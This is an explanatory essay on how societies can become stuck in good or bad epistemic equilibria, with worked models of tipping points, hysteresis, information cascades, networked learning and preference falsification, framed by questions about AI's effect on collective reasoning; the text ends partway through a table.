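# Can societies get stuck in good or bad epistemic equilibria, and what would that mean for the early path of AI?

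## What would it mean for a society to be stuck with good or bad ways of forming beliefs?

A society's epistemic state is how well it finds out, checks, shares and acts on what is true. It depends on laboratories, courts, newspapers and schools, as well as on what people do with a rumour at work. A country whose citizens all hold the right view of a vaccine may still be in a poor epistemic state if they believe it only because a minister announced it and would have accepted the opposite just as readily. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI endangers something similar, humanity's shared capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They think AI could also improve that capacity, though not by default.

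Better schools can improve a society's epistemic state and propaganda can worsen it, and these effects might outlast their causes if the resulting state sustains itself. Where most people check claims, liars soon lose their audience, so people have a reason to be honest. But if hardly anyone checks, a person who does spends time on it and gains nothing. A society could then stay in either condition for a long time with no outside force holding it there. Economists, ecologists and political scientists have long studied self-sustaining states, and most of the vocabulary for describing them comes from their work.

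*AI for Epistemics: The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to AI. It claims that AI could leave societies in a much better or much worse epistemic equilibrium than any they have known, and that their initial direction matters a great deal, because good reasoning tools help people recognise and build better ones, while bad tools hinder them. Lukas Finnveden made a more tentative version of this claim in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024).

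### The vocabulary

Seven further terms recur in arguments about whether a society is stuck. The examples beside them are imaginary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic equilibrium | An epistemic state that persists because, given what others do, people and institutions have no reason to change their own behaviour | Every reporter in a capital prints official statements unchecked, and one who checked would only file late |
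| Stable | Said of an equilibrium to which a society returns after a small disturbance | A forged letter fools several careful newspapers, which are as careful as ever a month later |
| Basin of attraction | All the starting points from which a society moves towards a given equilibrium | Whether 50 or 90 per cent of a field's scientists share their data at the start, sharing becomes universal |
| Tipping point | The boundary between two basins, beyond which a society moves towards a different equilibrium | In the same field, sharing dies out if it starts below 40 per cent |
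| Path dependence | The dependence of a later outcome on the order or timing of earlier events, and not only on present conditions | Two similar towns trust different newspapers because a different one reached each town first |
| Hysteresis | The failure of a system to return to its old state when the cause that moved it is gone | A censor leaves office, and editors still avoid the subjects he banned |
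| Lock-in | Path dependence so strong that leaving the state is very costly or impossible for a long time | Every court and school relies on one reference work, and a better rival can win no users until all of them switch |

Usage outside this list is loose, especially for "tipping point". *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) found 23 distinct features in researchers' definitions and warned that the term may cover different phenomena in political institutions and in ecosystems. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It requires feedback strong enough to drive itself, a threshold at which a small change has a large effect, and persistence afterwards. By this definition, a change that lacks any one of these is not a tipping point, though it may still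 be important.

Water shows hysteresis. Abrams and colleagues point out that it can cool below 0 °C without freezing, while ice melts at exactly 0 °C, so the temperature at which it changes state depends on whether it is cooling or warming. Dry grassland may also show hysteresis. *Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands* defines one level of rainfall below which productive land degrades and a separate level above which degraded land recovers.

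### What exactly persists

A society can be stuck with a single false belief even if its ways of forming beliefs are excellent. Its doctors might teach the wrong cause of a disease for a generation because the decisive study is expensive or because nobody has thought to doubt the textbook. This can do great harm, but once somebody runs the study, the journals and medical schools that spread the error will correct it.

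Being poor at finding errors is a more serious problem for a society than holding one persistent false belief, because it leaves the society without a way to correct its mistakes. The mistaken beliefs themselves need not last. In a town where nobody checks rumours, this year's rumour replaces last year's, and some rumours will be true by luck. So neither rapid turnover of beliefs nor a single persistent falsehood shows how good a society is at finding errors in general.

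A society may also get stuck with an unequal distribution of knowledge, in which an elite is well informed and the public is not. Officials might read accurate figures on a famine in confidential reports while the newspapers print invented ones. An average over the whole population would hide this gap, which matters because the best-informed people may have both the power and the motive to maintain it. Forethought leaves open whether powerful actors who pollute public information would become confused themselves or stay accurately informed for their own purposes.

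These problems have different remedies. A good experiment can end a false belief. Repairing the capacity to find errors requires many people and institutions to change what they do every day. Closing the gap between elite and public requires publication, which may have to be forced. Most of the theory of epistemic equilibria is about the capacity to find errors, as is the following example.

### A worked example: checking before repeating

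Suppose that a share *x* of the people in a society check claims before repeating them. Checking has a cost, *c*, in time and effort. It has a benefit, *bx*, which grows with the number of other people who check, since a reputation for accuracy is worth more among people who can tell accuracy from bluff. Economists call actions that pay more the more others take them strategic complements. (Checking can also pay less when others check, as when a reader leaves the work to his neighbours, and a society of that kind behaves differently.)

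Let the share of checkers change over time at the rate

*x*(1 − *x*)(*bx* − *c*).

The last factor is the net gain from checking. If it is positive, checkers do better than other people, who start to copy them, and if it is negative, people give up checking. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) reflects how often a checker and a non-checker meet and can compare their results. It is largest when half the population checks and zero when everybody or nobody does, because then there is no one different to copy.

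The share *x* stops changing at 0, at 1, and at *c*/*b*, where the net gain from checking is zero. Set *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, which makes the middle value 0.4. If everybody checks and a scandal or a fashion then lowers the share to 0.9, the net gain from checking is 9 − 4 = 5, and the share climbs back. If nobody checks and a few enthusiasts raise the share to 0.1, the net gain is 1 − 4 = −3, and they soon stop. Both ends are therefore stable. The middle value is unstable because the net gain is slightly positive at 0.41, so the share rises, and slightly negative at 0.39, so it falls. This makes 0.4 the tipping point between two basins of attraction.

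Suppose the share of people in a society who check is 0.55 and rising. If nothing changed, everybody would end up checking. Then the effort of checking rises from 4 to 6, perhaps because convincing forgeries have become common. This moves the tipping point to 0.6, above the current share, so the share begins to fall. By the time the effort returns to 4, the share is down to 0.3.

| Cost *c* | Share who check *x* | Net gain from checking | Rate of change of *x* |
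|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | +1.5 | +0.37 |
| 6 | 0.55 | −0.5 | −0.12 |
| 6 | 0.40 | −2.0 | −0.48 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −1.0 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 0.30 | +1.0 | +0.21 |

The decline continues even though the cost has returned to its starting level. This is hysteresis, in which the same conditions as before now move the society in the opposite direction. Recovery now requires a cost below 3, because the benefit of checking at a share of 0.3 is only 3. At a share of 0.1, the cost would have to be below 1, and as the share approaches zero, so does the required cost, so delay makes recovery harder. If the cost had returned to its starting level while the share was still above 0.4, the society would have recovered without further help. Most of the time available for lowering the cost comes early in the decline, when the trouble looks slight. Solving the equation shows that the fall from 0.55 to 0.4 takes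 about three times as long as the fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

A rise in the cost of checking can also weaken a society without any visible change. If everybody checks, they will all keep checking whether the cost is 4 or 6. But the society can recover from losing any share of its checkers below 60 per cent when the cost is 4, and only below 40 per cent when it is 6.

A system can leave a stable state because something changes the system itself or because something changes the conditions around it. *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems* describes both routes for ecological communities. In the example, a training campaign that raised the share of checkers from 0.3 to 0.45 would take the first route, with the cost still at 4. A free tool that lowered the cost to 2 would take the second. The same distinction explains why the term "tipping point" is ambiguous. The 0.4 in the example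 is a value of *x*, the state of the society, but *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* uses the term for the value of an outside condition at which the present state stops being stable. For a society in which everybody checks, that value is a cost of 10.

This model is only an illustration. Its numbers don't come from any actual society, and it is far from clear how anyone would measure *b*. The equation also assumes that everyone mixes evenly. In a real society, a share of 0.3 could mean three in ten people in every town, or an educated class who talk mainly to one another. In the second case, checking could be well worth the effort within that class while dying out everywhere else.

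### Telling an equilibrium from slow drift

A society that looks the same for thirty years may be at an equilibrium, or it may be changing too slowly to notice. We can tell which by disturbing it and seeing whether it returns to its earlier state. Suppose the share of people who check claims has been one in ten for as long as records go back, and a school programme doubles it. If the share falls back to one in ten within a few years of the programme's end, something is pulling it there, but if it stays at two in ten or drifts, there is no such pull.

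Abrams and colleagues express the test as a number, the loop gain *g*, which is the size of a disturbance after one trip round the feedback loop divided by its size before. The disturbance shrinks with each trip and the system returns to where it was if *g* is below 1, but the disturbance grows if *g* is above 1.

If a system returns to its earlier state after a small push, that equilibrium is stable, but there may not be a second one. To show that there is, someone has to push the system much further and find that it settles elsewhere under the same outside conditions. This is feasible with microbes. *What can ecosystems learn?* proposes starting a community from many different mixtures of species, letting each settle, and counting how many arrive at each end state, which also gives the size of the basins. Researchers can't do this with a whole society, so they rely on small groups in laboratories,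 comparisons between similar places, and the disturbances caused by wars, elections and new technologies. Even ecologists have little experimental evidence. *Experimental evidence for drought induced alternative stable states of soil moisture* (Robinson, Jones and colleagues, 2016) reported that repeated summer droughts had lastingly changed how a heath holds water, but noted that experimental evidence for the theory of alternative stable states was limited, although models and observation broadly supported it.

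A society that is changing slowly can also look stuck. In *Community assembly*, simulated plant communities often seemed to have settled into different permanent states when they were only converging slowly, and these temporary states were more common when plant mortality was low. People keep their habits for decades and their institutions outlive them, so if the analogy holds, two countries could differ in how they form beliefs for a century and still be converging.

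### Why persistence does not prove lock-in

*Stability of benthic ecosystems* points out that ecologists have used "stability" to mean both a system's return after a disturbance and its mere survival through time. Arguments about societies can easily confuse the same two senses. A bad epistemic state may last simply because its cause lasts. If a government jails journalists for forty years and the public is ill-informed throughout, the jailing is enough to explain the public's ignorance. Whether the press recovered after the arrests stopped would be better evidence of whether the society was stuck.

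People can influence one another without their society having more than one equilibrium. In the model of *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026), as in the worked example, people gain more from verifying claims when their neighbours verify too. Yet there is only one equilibrium if that influence is weak enough, specifically if ψρ(*W*) < 1, where ψ is the strength of the neighbours' influence and ρ(*W*) measures how strongly the network *W* passes influence along. Suppose each person's effort is 1 plus half the average effort of their neighbours. Everyone settles at an effort of 2. If everyone is pushed up to 3, their next efforts are 2.5, then 2.25, and so on back to 2. If the baseline of 1 drops to a half, effort falls to 1, and it recovers when the baseline does. Such a society could verify very little for a very long time because its baseline stayed low, without being locked into that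 state.

The past can also affect particular outcomes without affecting the long-run equilibrium, a distinction the political scientist Scott Page (2006) draws in *Path Dependence*. In his example from early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office. Who served in a given term depended on who had served before, but over the long run each man served about equally often. Page therefore treats evidence that the past affects particular outcomes as insufficient to show that it affects the equilibrium. Similarly, even careful evidence that last year's propaganda still affects this year's opinions does not show whether it will affect the opinions of the next generation.

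Lock-in is a stronger condition still. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, argues that some courses of political action are almost impossible to reverse once begun. The age of an arrangement doesn't show how hard it is to reverse. An old practice may be one that nobody has seriously tried to change, and a practice only five years old may already be beyond reform if everyone has built on it.

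## Can accidents of timing decide what a society believes?

A group can come to share a false belief just because of the order in which its members made up their minds, even if every one of them reasoned correctly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the standard demonstration in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An information cascade is a run of people who each copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. People in the model copy because earlier choices are evidence that at some point outweighs their own, not because they enjoy conforming or fear punishment for dissent.

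### How a cascade starts

Suppose people decide one after another whether to take a new medicine that is equally likely to work or not. Each person has one private piece of evidence, such as a cousin's experience, which points the right way with probability *p*, where *p* is more than a half. Everybody sees what earlier people chose but not why. Anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

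Suppose the medicine works. The first person has only her own evidence and follows it, so the second can infer that evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses his coin. If both take the medicine, the third person knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did too, which is enough to outweigh one unfavourable piece of his own. He takes the medicine whatever his evidence, so his choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after her. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first.

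Each pair of people therefore produces one of three results.

| Result | How it comes about | Probability | At *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right cascade | Both have correct evidence, or only the first does and the second's coin agrees with her | *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/2 = *p*(1 + *p*)/2 | 0.595 |
| Wrong cascade | Both have misleading evidence, or only the first does and the second's coin agrees with her | (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)/2 = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 | 0.195 |
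| No cascade yet | Their evidence conflicts and the coin goes against the first | *p*(1 − *p*) | 0.210 |

Let *W* be the chance that the group eventually falls into a wrong cascade. Either the first pair starts one, or the pair starts none and the next faces the same chance *W*, so

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)*W*,

which gives

*W* = (2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

At *p* = 0.7 this is 0.39/1.58, or about one in four. Cascades also start quickly. At the same *p*, more than 99% of groups are in one after six people.

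One person relying on her own evidence would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching others has made the group only slightly more reliable than its average member would be alone. Eleven people who showed one another their evidence and went with the majority would be wrong much less often.

| Accuracy of each person's evidence | One person alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | A majority of eleven is wrong |
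|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

The order in which people decide can determine the outcome, even when the group's information is the same. Suppose seven of ten people have correct evidence about the medicine and three have misleading evidence. If two of the three decide first, all ten refuse the medicine, but if two of the seven decide first, all ten take it.

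An expert who decides first can make later decisions worse. Suppose the first person's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. If the second person's evidence conflicts with hers, he copies her because hers is slightly better, whereas he would toss a coin if the two were equally good. Everyone after him copies her too, so the whole society relies on one person's evidence and is wrong 29 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first were slightly less well informed than the others. They suggest that it may be best for the least informed to decide first, although they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

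### Why a little news can end a cascade

The thousandth person in a cascade knows no more than the third did. At *p* = 0.7, the first two adoptions put the odds that the medicine works at about 3 to 1, and the odds are the same after a million adoptions. Someone with one piece of unfavourable private evidence puts the odds at 1.3 to 1 and still takes the medicine. If a newspaper then prints an unfavourable report that is no more reliable than one person's evidence, anyone who also has unfavourable evidence is left with odds of about 0.6 to 1 and refuses. Even a report that is right only 57 per cent of the time would be enough to make them refuse. People are then acting on their own evidence again, and those who come later can learn from their choices.

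Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much such reports would help a line of 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. With no public reports, the group ends in the right cascade with probability 0.81. One report on average raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98. Reports that arrive before anybody has chosen are less certain to help. A vague early report can persuade the first few people to stop acting on their own evidence, so that later people lose more information than the report provides.

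This fragility distinguishes cascades from other kinds of conformity. If people hide their views to escape punishment, or buy a product because it becomes more useful as more people own it, each new conformer makes the pattern harder to break, whereas people who join a cascade late do not strengthen it.

One example in the 1992 paper is a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers. None of them planted a new hybrid in 1945, 60 per cent did in 1947, and only 3 per cent did in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided it tasted worse. This may have been a mistaken cascade that collapsed, as the paper suggests, but the growers may simply have tried the hybrid for its yield and disliked the taste. Either way, they found out for themselves within a few harvests that they didn't like it.

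The argument that cascades are fragile assumes that people know they are in one, and understand that a million identical choices may reflect only two people's evidence. Someone who treats those choices as a million independent opinions will consider the matter settled, and no newspaper report will change their mind. A society that makes this mistake could keep a false belief for much longer than the model predicts.

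### What happens if some people have very strong evidence

In the example so far, nobody's private evidence favours one answer by more than 7 to 3, which is too little to overcome odds of 3 to 1. Smith and Sørensen (1996) prove in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that a group can settle permanently on the wrong action if and only if the strength of private evidence has an upper limit, as it does here.

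Suppose a wrong cascade is under way and a few people in the population are doctors who have each watched a hundred patients take the medicine. Eventually one of them has to choose, and she goes against the crowd. The next person reasons that her evidence must favor her choice by at least 3 to 1, so his confidence that the crowd is right falls to even odds or lower. One dissenter can therefore undo the effect of any number of followers. If there is no limit to how strong private evidence can be, people may well all act alike for long periods, but there is always some possible evidence that would change the next person's mind.

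The theorem is about what happens eventually. If one person in 10,000 has evidence strong enough to break a wrong cascade, about 10,000 people will make the mistake before such a person comes along. Others will also learn little from her dissent unless they think she is an expert and not a crank.

People who want different things can also stop learning from one another, even if they never all act alike. In the version of the paper published in 2000, Smith and Sørensen call this "confounded learning". For example, a new restaurant might always be half full in a town where half the people like spicy food and half don't. A passer-by can't tell which half is inside, so he can't learn from the crowd whether the food is spicy, and neither can the next passer-by. According to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, economists in this field have mostly neglected people's preferences because they concentrated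 on models with only two possible states of the world, in which the strength of the evidence is decisive.

### Communities that share their results

Scientists can abandon a true theory by accident, even though they publish their results as well as their choices, which ought to prevent cascades. *Learning from Neighbours* (1998), by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, models people who see how well each option works for their neighbours and use whichever looks best at the time. If everybody gives up on the best option after a run of bad luck, nobody produces any more evidence about it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

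The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied this model to research communities in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his simulations, communities in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed faster than sparsely connected ones, but more often settled on the worse theory.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Ten doctors know that an old treatment cures half of all patients. A new one cures 60 per cent, but the doctors know only that its cure rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. Each starts out 60 per cent confident that the new treatment is better, and stops using it if that confidence falls below 50 per cent. Every cure multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5 and every failure divides them by 1.5, so a doctor gives up once he has seen two more failures than cures. The chance that a doctor working alone ever gives up the better treatment is (0.4/0.6)²,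 or 4 in 9.

If the ten treat their patients one at a time and all hear each result before the next patient comes in, they act as a single doctor, and the chance that they all give up is still 4 in 9. If they work separately for some years before they share their results, the chance that all ten have given up is (4/9)¹⁰, or about 3 in 10,000. Whoever persisted can then convince the others. In the meantime, though, four or five of the ten will typically have gone back to the worse treatment.

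*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) varies the settings of Zollman's model and shows that communities whose members share results with few others do better only in a small range of cases in which learning is hard, because there are few researchers, little data or theories of nearly equal merit. If the ten doctors each treat one patient at the same time and then pool their results, there is a 17 per cent chance that the first round makes them give up. If they each treat a hundred patients before pooling, the chance is less than one in a billion. With that much data, bad luck is so unlikely to mislead the whole group that keeping its members apart has little benefit.

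### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the first well-known test in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Six people took turns to draw a ball from an urn, keep its colour private and announce which of two urns they thought it came from. The colour pointed to the right urn two times in three. *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, by Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, reports that an unbroken cascade formed in 64 per cent of 45 such rounds. But people whose own ball contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, which perfectly rational people would not do. Huck and Oechssler's *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999) also found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained subjects' choices much better than correct probabilistic reasoning did.

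A cascade has little time to collapse in a line of six people, so Goeree and colleagues ran the experiment with lines of 20 and 40 people. Students at two Californian universities earned a dollar for each correct guess and ten cents for each wrong one. Their private evidence was right five times in nine in some sessions and six times in nine in others. In theory, each line should have had one cascade that lasted to the end, but only 25 of 322 lines did. The average line had between three and eight cascades, depending on the session's settings, and 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had private evidence against it.

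Wrong cascades were more likely than right ones to reverse. When a wrong cascade broke, the next was right more than 21 per cent of the time, whereas a right one gave way to a wrong one in less than 6 per cent of cases. The paper explains this by assuming that people make mistakes, but fewer of them when mistakes are costly. Someone who goes against the crowd therefore probably has a reason, and others learn from that choice. Such stubbornness is irrational for the individual, but it helps move the group's beliefs towards the truth as more people choose.

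The correction was slow, however. Nearly four in five wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer. In one extra session, where private evidence was right three times in four, 28 of 30 cascades never broke. Better evidence makes a cascade more likely to be right but may also make a wrong one last longer, since people have more reason to trust those who chose before them.

Laboratory experiments also remove most of the social rewards for agreement. In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) tested an arrangement that rewarded people for matching others' reports and observed substantial cascades.

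### Running history several times

Most things that people come to like or believe have only one history, so nobody can tell whether a small change at the start would have altered it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by creating several histories at once. In two successive experiments, they offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors to a website. A fifth of the visitors chose songs with no information about anyone else's choices. The rest were randomly assigned to eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

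The study measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among the independent choosers. Different songs also succeeded in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the second experiment listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over the page, success became more unequal and less predictable.

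Some of that increase may have come from the order of the list, since people tend to start at the top whatever they think of other people's choices. The typical visitor listened to only one song, so most people never compared a popular song with a neglected one. Music is also a matter of taste, and downloading a mediocre song does no harm. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that early choices can decide what becomes popular, but weaker evidence that they can decide what people believe to be true.

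Michael Macy and colleagues applied the same design to political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They asked more than 4,000 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on issues where the parties had no familiar positions. Some answered independently. The others answered in separate groups, where they could see which party's supporters had so far tended to agree with each statement. Large differences between the parties appeared in these groups, but on many issues Democrats in one group took the position that Republicans took in another. The first few people to answer had apparently determined which party took which position.

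People were answering unfamiliar questions they had little reason to care about, so the result doesn't show that early accidents decided the parties' positions on taxation, where many people know which policy would cost them money. But it does make it risky to infer that two parties have deeply different values just because they disagree.

### False starts that faded

If early popularity makes a song more popular, a false report of popularity should too. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), with about 12,000 participants in another music market. They let the songs build up real download counts and then, in some worlds, inverted the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs gradually recovered, and the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. People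 in the worlds with false rankings also downloaded fewer songs altogether, presumably because the rankings led them to songs they didn't like.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argued that such recoveries are typical. He reanalysed earlier experiments in which inferior options started with a large advantage, and found that the advantage tended to shrink as more people chose.

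A simple case shows why a false lead can fade and still look like lock-in. Let *s* be the share of downloads that the worse of two songs has so far, and suppose the next person picks it with probability 0.2 + 0.5*s*. If the share is 0.9, that probability is 0.65, so the share falls, and it keeps falling until it reaches 0.4, where the share and the probability are equal. But each person's choice changes the share less as the total grows. If a forged record starts with 100 downloads, 90 of them for the worse song, that song's share will be about 0.65 when the total reaches 400, 0.53 at 1,600 and 0.46 at 6,400. The total has to quadruple each time to halve the share's distance from 0.4. A researcher who stopped at 400 might conclude that the forgery had succeeded for good. A website that displayed only the past week's downloads would correct itself much sooner.

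This kind of self-correction depends on people only partly following the crowd. If nearly everyone picked the leading song, its lead would last whether it was real or faked.

An older experiment replaced the people as well. In *The perpetuation of an arbitrary tradition through several generations of a laboratory microculture* (1961), Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell put small groups in a dark room with a fixed point of light. Such a light appears to move, and people who are alone usually say it moved a few inches. The experimenters planted accomplices who reported a far larger movement, and the subjects followed them. Each round, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, until no accomplices were left. The exaggerated estimates lasted for several more rounds, as subjects passed them on to newcomers who had never met the accomplices. But each newcomer also relied a little on what he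 saw himself, and the estimates gradually fell to what people report when nobody has misled them.

The light never moved, so no subject could have discovered his error by acting on his belief. Independent perception was still enough to erode the planted norm. This is encouraging, but the subjects had no reason to defend the norm, no elder punished them for doubting it, and they all looked at the light for themselves. A child who is taught a doctrine about the afterlife can't compare it with anything he has seen.

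### Which beliefs are open to accident

Accidents of timing have the most influence where people get little feedback on their beliefs. A farmer who plants poor seed gets a poor harvest, but someone who takes the wrong side on a new political issue gets no comparable feedback, because his opinion alone doesn't change the policy and he never sees what the other policy would have done. Accidents can therefore shape tastes in music, the reputations of people one will never meet and party positions on unfamiliar questions. They can shape beliefs about whether a well is dry or a bridge will hold only briefly, if at all.

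Feedback on the belief that people act on may not be enough to correct a mistake. The doctors who return to the old treatment see every day that half of their patients recover, as they expect, but they learn nothing more about the treatment they gave up. Such a mistaken belief can survive among careful and observant people, and ending it takes someone willing to keep testing an unpopular option.

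Accidents of timing mostly decide between options that look similar. A treatment that cured 90 per cent of patients would almost certainly survive a bad start, as the best songs did. But options that look similar can have very different effects. A drug that gave one user in two hundred a fatal cancer thirty years later would kill a great many people, yet hardly any user would see a reason to stop taking it.

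Timing alone is less likely to determine how well a society finds errors in general. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if honest public information keeps arriving, people in their model eventually settle on the right choice, whatever the first few did. In the drug example, a country that kept registers of prescriptions and deaths could discover the link. How long the mistake lasts therefore depends on whether anyone has a reason to keep such registers and is free to publish what they contain.

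## Why might a society stop seeking or telling the truth, and stay that way?

Finding out the truth takes effort and telling it can be dangerous, so most people do either only if they expect to gain by it. What they gain often depends on what others do. This dependence can trap a society in a bad epistemic state only if checking and honesty are strategic complements, meaning that people gain more from them when more others practise them, as with checking before repeating in the earlier example.

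### When other people's checking makes yours less useful

Some kinds of checking are strategic substitutes, meaning that each person gains less from checking when more people do it. Suppose that knowing which wells are safe this month is worth 10 to each villager, and that testing them takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4. A villager who doesn't test copies a random neighbour, and learns the truth only if that neighbour tested, because third-hand news is out of date. If a share *x* of the villagers test, each tester nets 10 − 4 = 6, while a copier gets 10*x* on average. The net gain from testing rather than copying is therefore 10(1 − *x*) − 4.

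At *x* = 0.5 the net gain is 1, so more people start testing, and at *x* = 0.7 it is −1, so some stop. The share settles at 0.6 from any starting point except 0 and 1, and even from those it moves towards 0.6 once a few people behave differently. There is therefore no tipping point and no trap, and temporary changes don't last. If the cost of testing rises to 6 for a few years, the share falls to 0.4, then returns to 0.6 when the cost comes back down. A campaign that persuades everyone to test for a year has no lasting effect either.

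A single stable state may still be a disappointing one. At *x* = 0.6, testers and copiers both end up with 6, which is what everybody would get if copying were impossible. The anthropologist Alan Rogers described this paradox in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988). The first people to copy avoid the effort of learning, so copying spreads until copiers do no better than learners, and the population as a whole has gained nothing. In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that the population can gain if people copy first and investigate only when the copied answer seems wrong. If villagers could always recognise a wrong answer, the first to use this strategy would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4.

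Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument about financial markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If share prices already reflected everything there was to know about companies, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices therefore have to stay inaccurate enough to reward some researchers. Research doesn't die out either, because the remaining researchers earn more as others leave.

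One person's checking is likely to substitute for another's when everybody can use the result. Once one newspaper has added up the figures in a budget, its rivals gain little by doing the same. Giving sources, keeping a reputation for accuracy, and speaking out against a government are more likely to be complements, because they depend on an audience that can recognise good work or on allies who share the danger. Some activities are both. A scientist gains less from repeating an experiment that ten colleagues have already repeated, but more from careful work if her readers are careful too. So a society might always have somebody checking the most sensational claims but gradually stop giving sources.

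### Hiding what one believes

People may keep quiet even when they know the truth, or at least know what they themselves think. Preference falsification means saying things in public that you don't believe in private, because of social or political pressure. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak. Their silence makes the opposition look weaker than it is, so others stay silent too.

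The number of people who speak out depends on more than how many want to. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before he joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins him, the third joins them, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the riot ends with the first person, because nobody is willing to be second. Reporters would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people with one madman among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

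If everyone in the second crowd did start rioting, each person would have enough company to continue. So the crowd has two equilibria, and a passing stranger who broke a window could move it from one to the other.

Such a delicate balance is unlikely to last. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individuals' behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. For instance, if each of the 99 bystanders had one chance in 1,000 of joining on a whim on any given day, someone would join after about eleven days on average, and the rest would follow. To keep people quiet for long, a government has to deter more than one of them. Suppose the police frighten everyone in the first crowd whose threshold is between 1 and 9 into waiting for ten others. Nine people would then have to join on a whim on the same day, which would happen less than once in a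 trillion years. But if the police stopped intimidating people and the old thresholds returned, the whole crowd would soon riot.

Something similar probably happened in Eastern Europe. Communist parties had ruled there for about forty years, and their fall in 1989 surprised their leaders, their opponents and foreign observers. In Czechoslovakia, the police beat student marchers on 17 November, and by the end of December the dissident playwright Václav Havel was president. Many people had long disliked these governments, but they had mostly seen one another obey, so they underestimated how many would join a revolt. By 1989 it was becoming clear that the Soviet Union would not send troops to rescue its allies, and each unpunished protest made the next one safer.

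In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, Kuran gave the same explanation for why the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the Russian revolution of 1917 came as a surprise. Only weeks before the Russian revolution, Lenin had said he would never see it. Kuran also said that people dislike falsifying their preferences. This helps explain why widespread falsification can end so fast, since people who have been waiting for a chance to speak need little persuading.

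Forty years of public obedience was therefore poor evidence that communist rule was secure. People can keep silent for decades and then speak out within weeks, and nobody can tell from their public behaviour how close they are to doing so. This is also a weakness of the theory, because any unexpected revolution can look in hindsight like the end of preference falsification, while a quiet country may be full of hidden opponents or of sincere supporters. The silence may not always end so easily. Czechs in 1989 still knew what they thought, but if parents hide their doubts even from their children, the next generation may have no hidden doubts to reveal when the danger passes.

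### Distrust that is justified

Free speech returned to much of Eastern Europe within months, but trust between people did not. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) models how distrust can sustain itself. Families raise their children to be civic or uncivic. An uncivic person who goes into business harms everyone else, perhaps by polluting a river or selling dangerous goods. Voters can make businesses apply for permits, but the officials who issue them come from the same population, and uncivic officials take bribes.

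Children who will live among honest people gain nothing by learning to cheat, but children who will live among bribe-takers do better if they learn to pay and take bribes. The model therefore has two stable equilibria. In one, everybody is civic and nobody sees a need for permits. In the other, everybody is uncivic, businesses need permits, and officials sell them.

Suppose an uncivic business does twice as much harm as the most productive entrepreneur does good. The model's equations then give these average payoffs.

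| Society | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Everyone civic, no permits | +0.50 |
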